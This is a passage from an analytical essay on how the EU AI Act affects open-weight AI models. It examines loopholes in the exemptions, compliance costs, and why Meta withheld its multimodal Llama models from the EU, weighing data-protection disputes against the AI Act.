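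Other scholars worry that the exemptions are too generous. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study "avoision", conduct that stays within the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They expect some firms to present models as open source, or as research, while keeping important details secret. They cite Japan as a precedent, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Because the Act was so new, they had little direct evidence about AI and relied mostly on analogies like this one.

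The guidelines came out a month after that paper and closed much of the open-source loophole, at least formally. Falsely labelling a model open source also gains a provider little, since it avoids only some documentation and, in the upper tier, none. The research exclusion seems easier to abuse because it depends partly on intentions. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a company that places a diagnostic device in a hospital room, sends live recordings to its laboratory and describes this as development. They think such tactics would probably break the law, but a regulator would first have to discover them. A broader exclusion like the one Wernick and Meding want would need to address this problem, and they agree that it shouldn't help companies avoid their duties.

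### What compliance costs

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or raise development costs by up to 17 percent. These figures come from studies of high-risk systems under the 2021 draft, which had no duties for general-purpose models, so they are little help in estimating the cost of a training summary.

A copyright policy and a data summary should cost a small fraction of what training does, if the team kept good records. The Commission's annex includes a model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 6.5 × 10^23 operations, almost the same as the university's model. At €2 an hour, a typical rental price in 2025, that training would cost about €740,000. At the upper threshold, the final run alone would cost about €11 million at the same rate. Even the full €400,000 would be under 4 percent of that, although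 the upper tier's evaluations and security measures could well cost more. The comparison is less reassuring for a university that received its computing time as a grant and has no money for lawyers.

### What developers have released since 2025

The Swiss model Apertus is very close to the worked example. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Its two versions have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which puts both in the lower tier. The developers chose the Apache 2.0 licence, removed data from websites that had opted out, and published a training summary and a Code of Practice document for the Act along with the weights.

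Apertus shows that a public research team can meet the Act's duties and still release everything. But we can't infer from it how hard this would be for others, because the project aimed to comply from the start and had a national supercomputer and legal advice. We also can't tell from a successful release how many smaller teams decided against publishing.

The flagship model of Mistral, a commercial developer, became more open after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Mistral's chief executive had argued against rules for models in 2023, and in July 2025 he joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause, but the company signed the Code of Practice that summer. The licence of its July 2024 flagship allowed only research and other non-commercial use. The successor, Mistral Large 3, was released in December 2025 with open weights under Apache 2.0. This counts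 against the prediction that the rules would drive open models out of Europe, but it isn't evidence that the rules encouraged the change. Competition from freely licensed Chinese models is at least as likely a reason. Mistral also keeps some models closed, as it did before the duties applied.

The best evidence for LeCun's view is the licence for Hunyuan-A13B, a text model from Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. Tencent published the model's weights in June 2025, but the licence doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. European researchers therefore have no permission to use a model that colleagues elsewhere can download freely. If a European company built a product on it anyway, the Commission would treat that company as the model's provider, and the company could also face a dispute with Tencent over the licence.

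The licence gives no reason for the exclusion. It was released five weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so the Act may have been a cause. But Tencent had already excluded the same three places from its licence for a video model in December 2024, and the United Kingdom had no comparable AI law on either date, so the Act can't be the whole explanation. It may not be the main one either, because all three places have strict data protection laws.

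## Why did Meta withhold multimodal Llama models from the EU?

Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models exclude the EU, as Tencent's licence does, but Meta's reasons are better documented. Meta announced the decision in July 2024. Most of the evidence suggests that the cause was a dispute over data protection law that had begun two months earlier, though the dispute doesn't explain every detail. Critics of EU regulation still often cite the decision as proof that the AI Act keeps open models out of Europe.

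### The dispute over training data

In May 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train its language models on their public posts, including comments, photos and captions. It would not use private messages or anything from the accounts of people under 18. Fratta (2024), who worked on privacy policy at Meta, wrote in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that the company had sent more than two billion notifications and emails since 22 May, with a link to an objection form.

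Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", which allows a company to proceed without asking permission if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who can then object. Asking for consent instead would have given Meta far less data, since most people ignore such requests.

The Vienna privacy group noyb complained to 11 national regulators in June. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* lists the allegations, including that Meta had no legitimate interest, that "artificial intelligence technology" was too vague a purpose, and that nobody could reverse the processing.

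Meta paused the plan on 14 June, apparently without a formal order from the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because the company's EU headquarters are in Dublin. Fratta said the regulator had requested the pause, and in its own notice, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the regulator welcomed a "decision by Meta" after "intensive engagement". The press often describes the request as an order. Meta did have good reason to listen to the regulator, which can fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

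The two sides also disagree about the months before the pause. Meta says it informed regulators in March and dealt with the little feedback it got. The Data Protection Commission confirms the date in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), but says it found a number of problems and told Meta about them.

### What Meta withheld and what it still offered

On 17 July, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its forthcoming multimodal Llama model from the EU, and blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment without naming a law. Axios reported that the decision also covered later multimodal models, which Meta wanted to use in products such as its Ray-Ban smart glasses. Text-only models were unaffected. Six days later, Meta released Llama 3.1, including the 405-billion-parameter version, in the EU as well as elsewhere.

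The first models Meta withheld were the two vision models of Llama 3.2, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, released on 25 September 2024. They accept images and text and produce text. The use policy attached to Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) denies the licence for multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU and to companies with their principal place of business there. Hugging Face's download pages for the models also blocked visitors from the EU, as Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*.

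Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same exclusion. It had a greater effect in April 2025 because every Llama 4 model was multimodal, so European companies had no text-only version to use.

Both policies make an exception for end users, so a person in the EU may use a product that someone else has built on these models. Under Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a Californian company may build an invoice-reading app on Llama 3.2's vision models, have its own developers in Berlin write the code, and sell the app to German customers, but a start-up based in Berlin may not build the same app. Axios had warned that the decision might also keep non-European companies from offering such products in the EU, but the licences allow them to do so. The exclusion therefore harmed European developers more than European consumers.

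### Which law was the obstacle?

Techzine's *Why Meta will keep its multimodal AI models out of Europe* attributed the decision to the AI Act. heise online's *Meta* left open whether the cause was the AI Act, the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Axios, which had spoken to a Meta representative, reported that Meta's problem was with how to train on European data under the GDPR, not with the AI Act.

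The timing makes the AI Act a less likely reason for Meta's decision. The Act entered into force two weeks after Meta's statement, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year after that. Meta could still have been planning ahead for the law.

Meta's choice of which models to withhold is stronger evidence that the Act's rules for general-purpose models weren't the reason. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU, even though it was the model most exposed to the Act, with nearly four times the training computation needed for the upper tier, which starts at 10^25 operations. The models it withheld were much smaller. The larger vision model was built on a text model that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the 1.77 million chip-hours Meta reports for the main visual training probably added less than half of that, which puts the total just below the threshold. The Act's model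 duties don't become stricter when a model can read images, so a company worried about those duties would have held back the 405B model first.

The Digital Markets Act is a slightly more plausible explanation. It limits how large platforms may combine personal data from different services without consent, which could affect a plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts together. But the act has no rule about publishing a model's weights, and Apple, not Meta, had cited it that summer when holding back AI features for the iPhone.

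Events in Brazil support the data protection explanation. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that Meta withdrew generative models there after the national data protection authority rejected the part of Meta's privacy policy that allowed training on users' data. Brazil had no AI law comparable to the EU's.

Meta also planned to launch the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR. Its representative told Axios that European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. The British regulator, the ICO, had also asked for a pause, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024), but Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead with training on British data. The pause lasted more than 11 months in the EU, which fits Meta's complaint about slow regulators. But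 the planned British launch can't on its own rule out the AI Act as the cause, because the United Kingdom had no such law.

### What the GDPR doesn't explain

The Llama 3.2 vision models were trained on data collected up to December 2023, months before Meta announced its plan to train on European posts, so the models it withheld did not use the disputed posts. When Fratta argued that without local data Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", he was explaining why the company's assistant, Meta AI, would not launch in Europe yet. His argument would also apply to Llama 3.1, which Meta released in Europe without that data.

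A dispute over training could still affect a release for legal reasons. In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators issued a joint opinion on AI models. They accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but said that a model may itself contain personal data and that unlawful training can make its later use unlawful. In the summer of 2024 nobody knew what the regulators would decide. Recognisable faces in photographs may have made Meta more cautious about image models than text models, although the company didn't say so in its statement.

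The exclusion also covers less territory than the GDPR. It applies only to the EU, while the GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area but not to the EU. The Llama 3.2 licence mentions that area when it specifies which Meta company is the contracting party, so its drafters knew the difference. A Norwegian company could therefore use the vision models under the same data protection law that supposedly prevented a Danish company from using them. This may be loose drafting, or a sign that Meta was responding to EU politics as well as to a specific legal risk.

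### Was Meta putting pressure on regulators?

Meta may also have withheld the models to bargain with the EU. When Apple held back its AI features in June 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, suspected a commercial motive. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* quotes her as calling the decision a "stunning, open declaration" that it was another way of disabling competition where Apple was already strong. Her criticism is harder to apply to Meta, which was giving its models away to competitors elsewhere and had no comparable dominance in the market for them.

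An open letter coordinated by Meta, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, is better evidence of a campaign. It was published on 19 September 2024 and signed by Mark Zuckerberg, LeCun and the heads of European companies such as Spotify and Ericsson. They called regulatory decisions in Europe "fragmented and unpredictable" and said that interventions by data protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty" about which data could be used for training. They asked for quick, consistent decisions that would let developers use European data, and warned that Europe would otherwise miss out on open and multimodal models. Six days later, Meta released Llama 3.2 and withheld its multimodal models from the EU. The letter shows that Meta was blaming data protection law at the time, and that LeCun put his name to that explanation.

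Meta could have withheld the models both as a bargaining tactic and out of legal caution. It faced real legal uncertainty, and it stood to benefit if that uncertainty hurt European companies that could complain to their governments. The decision also hurt Meta by delaying its own assistant in a large market. Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025 as a text-only chat feature, before it had trained on any EU users' posts, so the lack of local data was evidently not an absolute obstacle.

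### Training resumes

Meta began training on public posts from adults in the EU on 27 May 2025, after the Irish regulator had examined a revised plan and obtained changes. These included a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, and measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. The regulator also required a report on how well these safeguards worked.

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop the training in court. On 23 May the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction, finding on a preliminary review that the planned training violated neither the GDPR nor the Digital Markets Act. In August a court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation because the matter wasn't urgent enough. Both rulings allowed the training to continue, but they came from fast-track proceedings and didn't settle the law for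 the whole EU.

Meta did not then open Llama 4 to European companies. Its FAQ, which now appears beside documentation for its 2026 models, still describes the restriction. If the dispute over training had been the only reason for the restriction, Meta could have lifted it in the summer of 2025. But Llama 4 had disappointed many developers by then, and Meta may not have bothered to revise the terms of a model it was about to replace.

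### Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice

Meta did come into conflict with the EU over the AI Act in July 2025, when Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced that it would not sign the Code of Practice (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that the Code would "throttle" the development and release of the most advanced models in Europe.

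Kaplan's complaint resembles LeCun's, but he made it a year after Meta decided to withhold the multimodal models, so it can't explain that decision. His complaint was also narrower. He accused the Commission of going beyond the Act in the Code, but didn't say in that statement that the Act itself shouldn't regulate models.

Most of Meta's main competitors signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Google warned when it signed that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures show that developers of both open and closed models thought they could tolerate the Code, though it may still be burdensome, since a company may sign to avoid closer inspection.

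### Newer models in the EU

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model. Unlike the Llama exclusion, the move to a closed model applied worldwide. Meta has also kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). The same article reports that Zuckerberg suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

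Meta placed Muse Spark, a multimodal model, on the EU market on 8 April 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the AI Act requires. The summary lists Facebook and Instagram posts among the training data, but it names no individual public dataset and refers readers to another web page for details of Meta's crawlers. Muse Image, an image model, followed in July.

Meta needed less trust in European regulators for these releases than for Llama, because a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it at any time. Muse Glimmer is therefore a better comparison. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not exclude the EU. Meta released it on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained the power to enforce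 the AI Act's model rules. By then the Act had become stricter, but the main obstacles to training on European posts had gone. This timing is hard to explain if the Act was the reason Meta withheld the earlier models.

In October 2026 Meta also published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger multimodal model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Kitson links Meta's open releases to the Act's open-source exemption. The link is plausible for Glimmer if it stays below the upper tier. It is doubtful for Muse Spark Open, because Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many, but evidently not all, developers use the model for free.
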